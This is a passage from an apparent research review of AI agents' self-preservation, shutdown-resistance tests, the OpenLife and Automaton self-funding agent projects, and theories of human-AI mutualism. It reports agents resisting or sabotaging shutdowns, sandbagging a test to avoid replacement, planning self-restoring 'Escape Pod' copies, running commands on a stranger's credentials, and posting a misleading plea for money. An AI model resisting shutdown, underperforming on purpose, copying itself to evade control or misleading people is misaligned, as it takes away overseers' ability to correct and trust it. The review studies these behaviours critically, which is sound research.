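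The 38% figure is the share of cases in which an agent sabotaged a shutdown, and in AOinform's account that shutdown was its partner's. The summary of Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) instead says that 38% of AI agents sabotage their own shutdown. Saving a partner does not keep the agent itself running, so the result is not evidence of self-continuation. The talk of murder is also weak evidence of a motive, because in Szeider's studies changes in wording easily altered how the models described themselves.

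University of California researchers had reported similar behaviour earlier in 2026 and called it peer preservation. They suggested that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026), and that models might be copying the way people protect one another. Others found such language too human. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute preferred to say that "models are just doing weird things" that researchers should try to understand better.

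*SurvAIval* suggests that agents may simply object to losing something useful, which makes solidarity less necessary as an explanation. Its agents had to carry out a cost cut that would remove either themselves or an ordinary software tool. They resisted in 51% of episodes when the cut would remove them and in 64% when it would remove the tool. Replacing the partner with an ordinary program would show how much of Hagendorff's 38.3% comes from the partner being an AI.

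### Current models when somebody orders them to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) run the most extensive test of plain stop orders. They take a recording of a coding agent at work, cut it off at a random point, insert a shutdown request and ask a model to continue. Their six requests range from "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget and must terminate. None mentions deletion or replacement. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature that proves who sent the request.

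Seven models gave 63,000 responses in total. They failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified benchmark tasks, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark tasks, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a version without the signature check. In a third version, they planted a stop request in a file or query result that the agent read while working. The correct response in that version was to keep working, since anyone could have written the request. The table shows the Terminal-Bench 2 results.

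| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

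Without the signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 looks fairly resistant. With the check available, it always stopped and obeyed only one planted request, so much of its apparent resistance was probably caution about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, stopped readily for nearly anyone. A shutdown test that gives the agent no way to verify the order therefore counts sensible security as resistance. Grok 4.6 had a low rate, whereas Grok 4 was the most resistant model in Palisade's test, but the two tests are too different to measure how much xAI's models have changed.

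Doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. The most common reason the model gave there was that the task came first, at 25.8%. In another 18.5%, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

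Of the six requests, the budget warning is the closest to a survival condition. Without the signature check, it produced the most failures, 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. The message told the agent to stop, but in one run Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An agent that has to watch its balance reads such messages often, and may also respond to an order to stop by hurrying to finish its task.

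This method cannot detect an agent that keeps its operator from ordering a shutdown. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never requesting one.

### Current models when the decision is theirs

*SurvAIval* gives the agent more freedom to protect itself than SurvivalBench, which asked for a written choice. It provides simulated tools and records what the agent does with them. A simulated person brings the agent a problem, and the agent's own checks show that the solution would get it deleted, replaced, restricted or retrained. The person then leaves the decision to the agent and, in the main set of scenarios, says nothing more.

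Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents preserved themselves in 26.4% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 64% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 61%. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. In 70% of the self-preservation cases, the person never got the outcome they needed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate here, but when Biyani and colleagues ordered it to stop and let it verify the order, it failed to stop in at most 1.1% of cases. Obeying a stop order and giving up one's place voluntarily seem to be different dispositions, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. Some of the difference between the two studies also comes from how they count. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person in 43% of its self-preservation cases. *SurvAIval* counts this as a delay, but many operators would welcome it.

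In 12 scenarios, the study also reduced what the agent stood to lose by replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode in which it kept its settings and data. The share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. The share in which agents preserved themselves and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they preserved themselves and cited the task stayed at 12%. This is some of the best evidence that a threat to an agent's existence changes what it does, separately from any wish to finish its work.

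The effect is larger than the modest one Palisade found, perhaps because nobody had told these agents what to do. With DeepMind's clear instruction, a survival framing had no further effect, whereas these agents had to decide for themselves how much the loss mattered. The effect also depended heavily on the model. When the agents faced restriction instead of deletion, Claude Haiku 5.5's rate of blocked outcomes fell by 39 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed.

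Pairs of nearly identical scenarios suggest that agents have more than one motive. In one pair, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights (the numbers that make up the model), and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. In another pair, a coding agent was asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, so most of the resistance in the second version protected the clinic.

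Suspicion of a test does not seem to explain these results. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. The researchers saved the reasoning of three models, and two of them called nearly every episode a test but still preserved themselves.

Accepting a shutdown ranked near the middle of the study's nine types of decision by how often agents showed self-preservation. Giving up access or computing power ranked first, with self-preservation in 69% of episodes and at least some in all 15 models. Two of the types had only two scenarios each, so the exact ranking may change. But an experimenter who tests only whether an agent will accept a shutdown may miss its attempts to keep resources, which matter more when the agent has to pay for its own running.

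## OpenLife: six agents living on a budget on the open internet

The agents in *SurvAIval* were especially reluctant to give up access and computing power, but they worked with simulated tools. In OpenLife, the agents have real accounts and bills and interact with real strangers. Masumori and colleagues, artificial-life researchers in Japan, put the first of six LLM agents online in late March 2026, gave it a budget and considered it dead if the budget ran out. Their paper covers about twelve weeks, to mid-June.

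The OpenLife paper describes the project as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. The researchers kept rebuilding the agents while observing them, often at the agents' own request, so the paper is much better evidence of what such agents do than of why they do it.

### Six agents and the people behind them

None of the six agents has an assigned task. The agents sami and uro run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an agent called me runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The sixth, nyx, runs on a local machine using Gemma 4 26B, a smaller Google model. The agents talk to each other and to the researchers on Discord, a chat service, and post publicly on X. A seventh agent, kei, changes the project's code and settings under human supervision.

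An agent can't obtain an identity or a wallet by itself, so the researchers do a lot to keep the agents going. They open accounts for them, repair failures and build tools that the agents ask for, but they don't direct the agents' day-to-day behaviour.

The agents produced a lot of work that did nothing to keep them running. Uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and liv made animations out of text characters. The agents in AI Digest's free weeks behaved similarly, although they had no budget to run out of.

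### What lasts from one waking to the next

OpenLife extends OpenClaw and stores an agent's memories in a graph. A background process breaks the agent's experience into short statements, and a language model judges which statements are related, how, and how strongly. A link can mean, for example, that one event caused another or gave a reason for it. After about ten weeks, the main part of sami's graph had 2,690 statements and names with 10,210 links between them. One of its clusters is labeled "Monetization Dead Ends".

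An agent that pays for every call to the model can last longer if its memory uses fewer tokens. In a test with 12 questions, searching sami's graph took 721 tokens per question, while giving the model an index of the whole memory took 20,226, about 28 times as many. The graph's answers scored slightly higher for relevance (2.53 out of 3, against 2.36), but that difference means little with so few questions. The index gave more complete answers.

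The agent also writes its own standing instructions. One process reviews the agent's actions and their results, and revises a policy file when the same lesson recurs. Another proposes edits to the identity files. Like OpenClaw's stock files, these go into every later prompt, so the agent could keep repeating a tactic that once brought in money.

Each agent's self-directed writing was barely distinguishable from the others' in early April and most distinct in mid-May. The agents run on several models, so some of this difference could come from the models instead of the files. Comparing only sami and uro, which share a model, would help settle that.

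The third thing that matters for persistence is the heartbeat, the schedule on which an agent wakes, which nearly ruined sami in its first days. Every five minutes sami woke, read its notes, found nothing to do and wrote that it was going back to sleep. In *$600 to Live* (sami openlife, 2026), a post from its third day, the agent counted more than 40 such wakings, which took $0.85 of its $1 daily budget, or about two cents each. At that price, even OpenClaw's default of one waking every half hour would use up the whole dollar in a day.

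The researchers lengthened the interval to 24 hours and let the agent set its own alarms. Around the same time, the agent took the name sami and rewrote its identity file, which now ended with a message to its next self: "good morning. Start reading here." Masumori and colleagues take this as evidence that "a crisis in persistence conditions can reorganize self-description".

The agent's own account suggests more ordinary causes. That same day, its creator had pointed out that "openlife" was the framework's name, asked whether it wanted a name of its own, and told it that it would have to earn its living.

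### Earn a living or die

By that account, sami's first instruction was "Live freely". Soon afterwards, on the afternoon of 29 March, its creator told it that it had $600 in total and thirty days, after which it would have to earn its own living or die.

sami openlife responded a day later in *I'm Building a Survival Kit for AI Agents (Because I Need One)*, announcing an open-source package for managing memory, setting alarms, and tracking a budget and income. It said it was building the package because it would stop existing unless it found a way to earn money.

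This is both self-continuation and resource seeking, and the operator had asked for it. The tone of the posts is weaker evidence. In the first post, the agent reviewed its possible sources of income and concluded that its "greatest weapon" was its own experience as an AI that might die within a month, so the drama was part of its plan to earn money. The posts agree with the paper on practical matters such as the heartbeat and the $600.

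The agent did all this while its system prompt contained an instruction not to preserve itself. The researchers removed that instruction about four weeks later.

### The clause that OpenClaw added and OpenLife removed

The dated history of OpenClaw's documentation shows that the developers added a safety section to the system prompt on 31 January 2026. They wrote in OpenClaw's *Agents*, the record of that code change, that they wanted to discourage agents from seeking power or modifying themselves, and to make clear that safety and oversight come first when instructions conflict.

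The section begins "You have no independent goals" and instructs the agent not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition or power, and to avoid long-term plans that go beyond the user's request. The agent must put human oversight above finishing the task and comply when somebody asks it to stop, pause or undergo an audit. It may not persuade anyone to give it more access or disable safeguards. It also may not copy itself or change its system prompt or safety rules unless somebody explicitly requests this.

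The developers credited Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, as their inspiration. They also included the section in the prompts for sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts for part of a job, although these prompts leave out much else. Their tests check that the sentences appear in the prompt, not what an agent does after reading them. OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation still includes the section and notes that operators can disable it by design.

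Masumori and colleagues disabled it in late April. They described the agent as artificial life instead of a personal assistant and removed its default habit of staying silent when idle. They also changed OpenClaw's labels in the transcripts that the agents read, from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other", so that an agent would no longer read its own past words as an assistant's.

They removed the clause because they think agents can't organise themselves around their own persistence while the prompt forbids it. They suspect that the models already have this disposition, partly because of the group's Sugarscape results, and that agents have mainly lacked a place to act on it. They claim only to have cleared the way for autonomy by removing the clause, not to have programmed it.

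Masumori and colleagues quote only the clause's ban on self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition and power-seeking. They do not mention whether the agents kept the sentences about stop requests and copying. This matters because an operator who wants to study self-maintenance could drop that ban and keep the order to stop when told.

The clause also did little against a direct demand from the operator in Sami's first month. Sami's standing text said "do not pursue resource acquisition", but its creator then told it that it must earn money or die. Sami followed the second instruction, which was more specific and more recent. The clause may still have restrained Sami in other ways, for instance by discouraging it from acting when nobody had asked for anything.

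### A steep rise in unprompted messages

To see what changed, Masumori and colleagues sorted the agents' roughly 10,500 Discord messages into reactions, which came within 15 minutes of a message from a person or another agent, and spontaneous messages. At first, nearly all were reactions. After the prompt change, spontaneous messages rose steeply and eventually made up most of the total.

The researchers write that the change to the prompt "plausibly drove much of the behavioral shift", but that it was only one of several changes and they "cannot cleanly separate emergence from the reframing". Emergence here means that the agents became more self-directed through their own memories and experience, while reframing means that they behaved like artificial life because the prompt now called them that.

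A third possibility is that some of the rise follows almost directly from the instruction about silence. An agent that stays silent when idle will send few messages that count as spontaneous. If an operator removes that habit, the agent will send more of them even if it has no interest in surviving.

The measure also does not distinguish messages by topic, so a remark about a new piece of music counts the same as a plan to find paying work. Masumori and colleagues do not report how often the agents tried to earn money, save money or secure access before and after the change, although these activities are closest to what the clause forbade. The steep rise is therefore evidence of more initiative, but not yet of more self-preservation.

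The 15-minute rule has a further weakness, which is that it depends on how busy the chat is. Suppose that an agent posts at random times, and that everyone else together sends $\lambda$ messages an hour, also at random. The chance that nobody has written in the last quarter of an hour, so that the agent's message counts as spontaneous, is

$$P = e^{-\lambda/4}.$$

The spontaneous share would be 22% if the other agents sent six messages an hour and 47% if they sent three, so halving the traffic would roughly double the share without any change in the agent. Real conversations come in bursts, so the exact figures mean little, but the effect should go in the same direction. This effect cannot explain a rise in the number of spontaneous messages, but it may partly explain why their share stayed high after 9 May, when the researchers capped the agents' spending and the total number of messages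 fell.

### What else changed during the run

| Change | How it could affect unprompted activity |
|---|---|
| Heartbeat lengthened in the first days, later under the agent's control | Changes how often an agent has a chance to act |
| More agents joined | Gives each agent more messages to react to |
| Assistant identity, safety clause and silence when idle removed (late April) | Allows independent plans and makes speaking up normal |
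| Separate chat sessions merged into one record, speakers relabelled | Lets the agent carry a thought from one conversation to another |
| Allowance of $15 a day (from 9 May) | Caps the total amount of activity |
| Rework of the information fed to the agent | Changes what the agent has in view when it decides what to do |
| New background processes, tools and sensors throughout | Give the agent suggestions and new things to do |

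The background processes make it especially hard to call an agent's actions "spontaneous". One process scans the agent's memory and surroundings and lists what the agent could do now. Another prompts it with a reflective question. If the agent then posts a message, it is responding to a prompt from the scaffold, not from a person.

The agents also knew something about the study. The researchers did not describe the experiment in the prompts, but they did not hide it, and several agents discussed the research and proposed changes that the team adopted. In *What It's Like to Read a Paper About Yourself*, a post on sami's blog from after the period that the paper covers, samiopenlife describes how kei gave it the draft of a follow-up paper in which it was both a subject and one of the six authors. An agent this involved in the research may be drawing on the researchers' ideas when it writes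 about its continuity.

Masumori and colleagues regard the constant rebuilding as part of the method, because they can't observe an agent shaping its surroundings if they keep those surroundings fixed. That is a fair defence of the project as exploration, but it leaves the effect of the clause unknown. The team could measure that effect fairly simply by restoring the clause in some of the agents for two weeks, changing nothing else, and then removing it. If attempts to earn money or secure access rose and fell with it, the clause would be a likely cause. Outsiders can't easily run this test because the team has not released the full code.

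### From $600 to an allowance

Each agent was originally supposed to run until it had spent its $600. None earned enough to keep going. Masumori and colleagues attribute this both to the agents, which were not yet good at sustained work that nobody had assigned, and to the internet, where an agent has almost no way to earn money. Sign-up forms, phone checks and captchas are all designed for human users.

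samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, lists what this looked like for one agent. The blogging site dev.to banned its account after about 30 days of regular posts, and Zenn, a Japanese site, suspended another. A marketplace for agents rejected all of its bids, and a second one never brought it any work. A third publishing site limited how often it could post. Its only income had been $50 in the second week, for building a bot.

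From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents running with an allowance of $15 a day, which they call a basic income. According to *What $15 a Day Buys You*, a post by the agent samiopenlife from its 58th day, the agent stopped when it overspent and started again when the budget was reset at 7 a.m. the next day. Running out of money now only paused the agents, so the budget had become a spending cap rather than a condition of survival.

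The threat of death was probably not the main reason the agents began to act unprompted. Sami heard about the threat on its third day, but the agents remained mostly reactive for weeks, and the spontaneous share stayed high after the allowance had largely removed the threat. This evidence is only suggestive, because the share depends on traffic and an agent may keep believing in a threat that no longer applies.

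Sami apparently did, or at least wrote as if it did. In the post from day 79, it put its budget at $30 a day, twice the figure in the paper. It told readers that "if nothing changes, the budget runs out and I stop", although three weeks earlier it had described a budget that refilled every morning. It then asked them to buy a collection of its essays for $5.

The terms may have changed in between, but the post's arithmetic suggests confusion. The agent multiplied $30 by all 79 days, including the first six weeks, when it had no allowance. A model that reconstructs its finances from old notes can get them wrong without intending to deceive. Although the money here was real, the effect on a reader is much the same as that of the false pleas for credits in Emergence World.

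About a week later, on day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a short book that Sami had compiled from its essays. Sami noticed the sale about a day afterwards. Masumori and colleagues count it as the first independent income. They don't discuss why the earlier $50 doesn't count, but presumably it is because they exclude tasks that they had assigned.

In August, sami was still running, and *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* (samiopenlife, 2026) advertised three volumes at $5 each. At $15 a day, sami would have to sell three books every day to cover its costs, before any fees.

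### Proof of life and the Escape Pod

The agents also had to deal with strangers. Liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking whether the sender was legitimate. Sami built a small game largely because someone on a forum asked for one. Neither incident did serious harm, but afterwards the agents began to record how much they trusted each contact. One agent exposed a fraudulent job marketplace and warned the others.

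The agents then tried to prove that they were themselves, because an outsider can't easily tell a continuously running agent from a person who prompts a model by hand and posts the results. Sami proposed three kinds of evidence, which the other agents adopted: a credential that the agent obtained by getting through an authentication step without help, an unbroken record of running on its own budget, and signatures from established agents that recognise it as the same peer. The researchers consider the signatures the hardest to forge.

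For these signatures, an agent computes a hash of its memory, a short code that changes whenever the memory does, and other agents sign the hash. Masumori and colleagues call the resulting network a Web of Trust. A signature can show that an agent's peers recognised a particular memory at a particular time, but it can't rule out that someone was steering the agent. In OpenLife, all of the established peers belonged to the same operator.

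The same group of agents designed the "Escape Pod", a plan for an agent to survive the loss of the machine it runs on. An encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere only after the other agents agree that the host is dead. If the plan worked, it would remove the weakness that Qu and colleagues noted in agents that earn enough but run on a single host.

Masumori and colleagues write that they have so far not seen the agents "autonomously pursuing harmful escalation, resource capture, or attempts to bypass containment". The Escape Pod is consistent with this, because they report no migration, they knew about the plan, and an agent cannot copy itself without agreement. People who run servers routinely make similar plans for hardware failures.

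When a host goes silent, the other agents may be unable to tell whether it crashed or its operator switched it off. A working Escape Pod could then restart an agent that somebody had deliberately stopped, even if the agents were only following their protocol and did not intend to resist shutdown. *SurvAIval* counts undoing a shutdown as self-preservation, and OpenClaw's clause forbade agents to copy themselves without an explicit request.

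The statement about containment is also limited by what the researchers could observe. The agents produced about 70,000 turns of transcripts, and Masumori and colleagues do not describe how they searched them for attempts to get around limits. They acknowledge that the result is no guarantee of safety, because they meter the agents' resources, monitor the agents and can halt any of them.

### Dependence as a form of alignment

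Masumori and colleagues use this record to make an argument about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want. They suggest that alignment could mean compatibility between what an agent needs to persist and what the people around it need, instead of obedience to imposed limits. An OpenLife agent needs a budget, access to platforms, human oversight and recognition from its peers, so damaging those relations reduces its own chances of continuing. Self-maintenance might therefore help keep its behaviour acceptable.

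*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) traces this idea to the writer Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would depend on people and so treat them kindly. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) defends a more guarded version called conditional mutualism, in which AI also relies on people for energy, maintenance and legal permission, but sanctions and other forms of governance are needed to sustain cooperation.

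OpenLife offers some support for the argument, because the agents' dependence on an audience pushed them towards behaviour that the audience preferred. When the agents posted in bulk, people mostly ignored them, and someone once dismissed their posts as "slop". The agents responded by writing less, trying to produce things that only they could write, and putting more effort into individual relationships.

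But dependence can also reward persuasion. Sami aimed its warning that it was about to run out of money at the same readers. An agent that lives on donations gains from a moving story whether or not the story is true, so needing people's support doesn't in itself give it a reason to be honest with them.

### When an agent needs people less

The more serious objection is that success removes the agent's dependence on people. A regular income would replace the allowance. The Web of Trust lets recognition by other agents partly replace recognition by people, and a working Escape Pod would make any particular host less important. If an agent behaves well because it needs people, each of these achievements gives it less reason to behave well.

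Lo and Zhao turn this objection into a mathematical model. In the model, lineages of AI compete, and each lineage is a family of copies that share the same weights and infrastructure. A self-directed copy spends everything on its own reproduction, while an aligned copy gives up a fraction $c$ of its reproduction to provide a service to people. In each generation, a failure hits the whole lineage at once with probability $p$, after which the copies need restoring.

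People try to restore the aligned copies. They reach an aligned copy with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so that $s = 1$ means perfect accuracy and $s = 1/2$ means that they make no distinction. Let $k$ be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. If people offer restoration but no other reward, and $s$ is above one half, the share of aligned behaviour that natural selection favours is

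$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1} - \frac{(1-p)\,k}{2s-1},$$

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is above one. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance against a failure. The second is the loss from restoring the wrong copies, and the third is the loss from the lineage's ability to help itself.

Lo and Zhao's example uses $p = 0.02$ and $c = 0.10$. If people identify aligned copies with perfect accuracy and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours 20% aligned behaviour. This falls to about 10% if the lineage can do a tenth of what people can to restore it, and to zero at about a fifth, long before the lineage can do without people. If people identify the aligned copies no more than about 85.5% of the time, selection favours no alignment, even in a lineage that can't restore itself.

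OpenLife pays every agent a basic income whatever it does, which corresponds to $s = 1/2$ in the model, where dependence creates no advantage for alignment. The researchers' power to halt an agent probably does more than the income to reward acceptable behaviour, because they use it only when an agent misbehaves.

Lo and Zhao also consider a lineage that can spend resources on improving its own recovery. Once a unit of resources protects the lineage more when spent on recovery than on serving people, selection favours dropping the service entirely. This change is sudden, unlike the gradual decline in the example above. An Escape Pod that cost little and worked well would be an investment of this kind.

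The model describes competition between large populations over many generations, while OpenLife has six agents that do not reproduce. The model shows how the incentive could disappear, but not that any of these agents would change its behaviour. Part of the analysis also supports Masumori and colleagues. Lo and Zhao find that, under their assumptions, an AI lineage that cannot restore itself at all can't drive the human population to zero, because it depends on people. This holds even if the AI has no goodwill towards people and provides too little service for them to flourish.

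Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar conclusion from bargaining theory. Suppose that the AI does not care about people at all. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of its output that it could still produce without them, and $x$ the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before AI existed. A division of resources can leave both sides better off only if

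$$\theta < 1 - x.$$

For example, if AI doubles what people can do with a given amount of resources, people need half of the total. Such a deal is then possible only if the AI would lose more than half of its output without people. Raising the AI's overall capability does not change this condition, but making it more independent does.

People might keep some leverage over an AI that no longer needs them if they could cause it losses that were large compared with what it produces. Mohseni assumes that both sources of leverage weaken as AI becomes more capable, and concludes that mutual need can't substitute for an AI that cares about people. That assumption could be wrong. Mohseni acknowledges, for example, that AI might keep depending on people if new tasks for them continued to appear.

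OpenLife's results don't yet favor either view, because its agents remained almost completely dependent on people. Someone who believes in alignment through dependence would expect such agents to behave acceptably, and so would someone who thinks this alignment fails once agents succeed. To tell the views apart, researchers would have to follow an agent as its income or ability to recover grew, and see whether it treated people differently as it needed them less.

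## Automaton and Spore.fun: agents that pay for their own computing

OpenLife's agents could not cover their costs, so the researchers gave them an allowance. In February 2026, about a month before OpenLife began, Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway Research, released an agent designed to manage without one. *Automaton*, the introduction to the agent's open-source code, describes an agent that improves and copies itself, needs no human operator, and "stops existing" if it cannot pay.

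### A wallet, a rented server and a falling balance

When someone starts an automaton, it creates its own cryptocurrency wallet and receives a name and a first instruction from its creator. The scaffold then calls the model in a loop, and each call includes the agent's identity, balance and history, and a label for its financial state. The agent can run commands on a rented server, register web addresses, put programs online and make payments. Like a stock OpenClaw agent, it has an identity file it can rewrite and a heartbeat that keeps running scheduled checks while the main loop sleeps.

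Conway Cloud, the project's own service, provides the server and the model calls. It accepts stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency) and requires no account in a person's name. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen explained this design by arguing that current models are capable enough, but a person still has to log in, hand over credentials or approve a payment before an agent can do anything important.

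As the money runs out, the agent passes through four states.

| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| Normal | The agent uses a leading model and wakes often |
| Low compute | It switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | It calls the model as little as possible and seeks "any path to revenue" |
| Dead | The balance is zero and the agent stops |

The scaffold monitors the balance and has a built-in mode for saving money, so an automaton that economises may show no more survival instinct than a laptop that dims its screen when the battery is low.

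Switching to a cheaper model can also make an agent run out of money sooner. An agent that earns $9 a day and spends $12 loses $3 a day. If a cheaper model halves its costs to $6 but reduces its earnings to $2, the agent loses $4 a day.

A successful automaton can rent another server, put money into a new agent's wallet and write that agent's first instruction. The new agent then has its own balance to maintain. An automaton can also edit its own source code while it runs, although the scaffold logs all edits and limits how fast the automaton can make them.

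Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* sums up the design as "Survival is the design goal, not task completion". An automaton's actions to stay solvent are therefore evidence of how well it carries out its assignment.

### A constitution that ranks harm above survival

Every automaton has a constitution of three laws, which it may not edit and which it passes on to its offspring. The first law forbids harming people physically, financially or psychologically, as well as deception, theft and breaking into systems. If the agent is unsure whether an action would cause harm, it must not act. This law overrides everything else, "including survival".

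The second law requires the agent to earn its existence through honest work and forbids spam and scams. It repeats that the first law comes before survival: "Accept death rather than violate Law One." Under the third law, the agent may not misrepresent what it is or does, and its creator has full rights to audit it. The agent does not have to obey strangers, however, and should guard its reasoning and strategy from manipulation.

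On paper, the constitution clearly puts avoiding harm before staying alive, whereas Chopra's agents were told to make money "by any means necessary". But the wording for the critical state, "any path to revenue", fits poorly with that priority, and DeepMind's shutdown tests showed that an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on which of two instructions sounds more important.

The laws let the creator audit the agent but, unlike OpenClaw's safety section, don't require the agent to stop when the creator asks. It is also unclear what counts as financial harm. Some automatons reportedly tried to make money on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and winners take money from those who bet the other way.

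COAI Research, analyzing the project, objects that "A Constitution Is Not Alignment". BestHub's *Automaton* reports that critics similarly doubt whether an agent can truly understand and obey the laws. The agent could still ignore the laws even though file protection stops it from rewriting them.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether automatons obey the first law when they are short of money. A simple test would be to offer an automaton the same well-paid but harmful job in each financial state and compare how often it accepts. The test would have to use the same model throughout, because the scaffold normally switches models as the balance changes.

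### 18,000 registrations and a maxed-out credit card

More than 18,000 agents registered within days of the launch, according to Nancy (2026) in the PANews article *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment*. This is weak evidence of a working economy, because one person can start many agents, and each agent can add itself to the public blockchain register with a wallet and an identity but no customers.

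There is even less evidence about what the agents earned. Wen told the interviewer that thousands of them were running and checking for new versions of their code, but was vague about which ones made money and how. Wen's explanation was that an agent with a profitable strategy wouldn't advertise it, any more than a human trader would. That is plausible, but the lack of reported profits could also mean that the agents earned nothing.

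Wen's account of the costs is more informative because it shows that, at least in the first days, Wen was paying part of the agents' bill. Wen was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents were using them up within minutes, and Wen had reached the limit on several personal credit cards.

Supporters of the idea also created a cryptocurrency called CONWAY. Its total market value briefly passed $11 million before the price fell sharply. That value came from speculation on the project and is not evidence that customers were paying for the agents' work.

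There seem to be no public figures for how many of the 18,000 automatons were still running after their first month or ever covered their costs. Bankless wrote that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at a meaningful scale. At the time of the interview, the project had announced no funding and had no settled business structure. Other developers have copied the code.

### Buterin's objection and the case for building in the open

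Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, answered Wen's announcement with "Bro, this is wrong." His main objection, quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, was that Wen was "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, a longer distance between people's values and an AI's decisions makes the AI more likely to pursue the wrong objective.

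Buterin thought the approach would for now produce "slop" that solves nobody's problems. Once AI became truly dangerous, he thought, the same approach would maximise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" (quoted by CryptoRank). He also saw a contradiction in calling an agent self-sovereign when its model comes from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. That dependence makes the danger less immediate, because the company can stop serving the model.

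Wen could reply that the market gives an agent feedback. An automaton that produces nothing anyone wants will run out of money, which is a quicker and harsher correction than many AI products face. But a payment shows only that one customer was satisfied. Someone who has to delete the agent's unwanted emails pays it nothing, so they have no influence on its balance.

Wen argues that somebody will build such agents anyway, so it is safer to build them in public, where others can watch them develop. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, similarly argued that telling people what not to build is futile and that it makes more sense to shape the platforms on which such agents run. Nader Dabit, a former head of developer relations at Eigen Labs, thought the experiment was worth running even if it failed.

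The open code helps people study the scaffold, but it is only what all automatons start with, and each can rewrite its copy. The third law tells them to guard their strategies, and Wen expected the profitable ones to keep their methods to themselves. Outsiders can see payments on the blockchain, but not necessarily what an agent did to earn them.

### Emails from agents looking for work

Hobbyists and their agents have published many accounts of agents trying to earn a living. These are self-reports, often written by the agent, and an agent that sells its account has a financial incentive to make it interesting. The accounts illustrate what agents try, but they can't show how often it works.

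In September 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, posted an email from an agent that described itself as about 12 days old. The agent was interested in Shevlin's work on machine minds and was looking for paid freelance work to pay for its tokens. The post prompted the writer Conor Bronsdon to look into agents that people had set up on a platform called iLands. Bronsdon describes commissioning one of them in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (2026).

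The customer paid for the novelty of the arrangement as well as for the writing. Novelty is a poor basis for a steady income, because emails from struggling agents will become less interesting as people receive more of them. Some recipients were already annoyed. *Dan, stop encouraging it* (2026), published the same month in the newsletter Things That Caught My Attention, describes agents soliciting work from freelancers and journalists as "algorithmic spam".

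An agent can also earn money by publishing in volume. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. OpenLife's sami had earned $50 by its 79th day.

Outsiders can rarely check such accounts. Nicholas Zinner runs a daily newsletter with an agent called Beacon Bot, which shares the byline. After six months, they searched for other agent-run operations whose agent had a continuing job, made decisions with consequences and left a record outsiders could inspect. *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web* (Zinner, 2026) reports that only a handful qualified. Many others called themselves autonomous without showing how much the agent decided, and most published no history of the agent's mistakes.

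Zinner's own record, which is more candid, shows that in its first week the project put its production database in its code repository and mistook GitHub's login page for a list of popular projects. An agent on a tight budget might not survive many such errors.

### What an agent has to earn in a day

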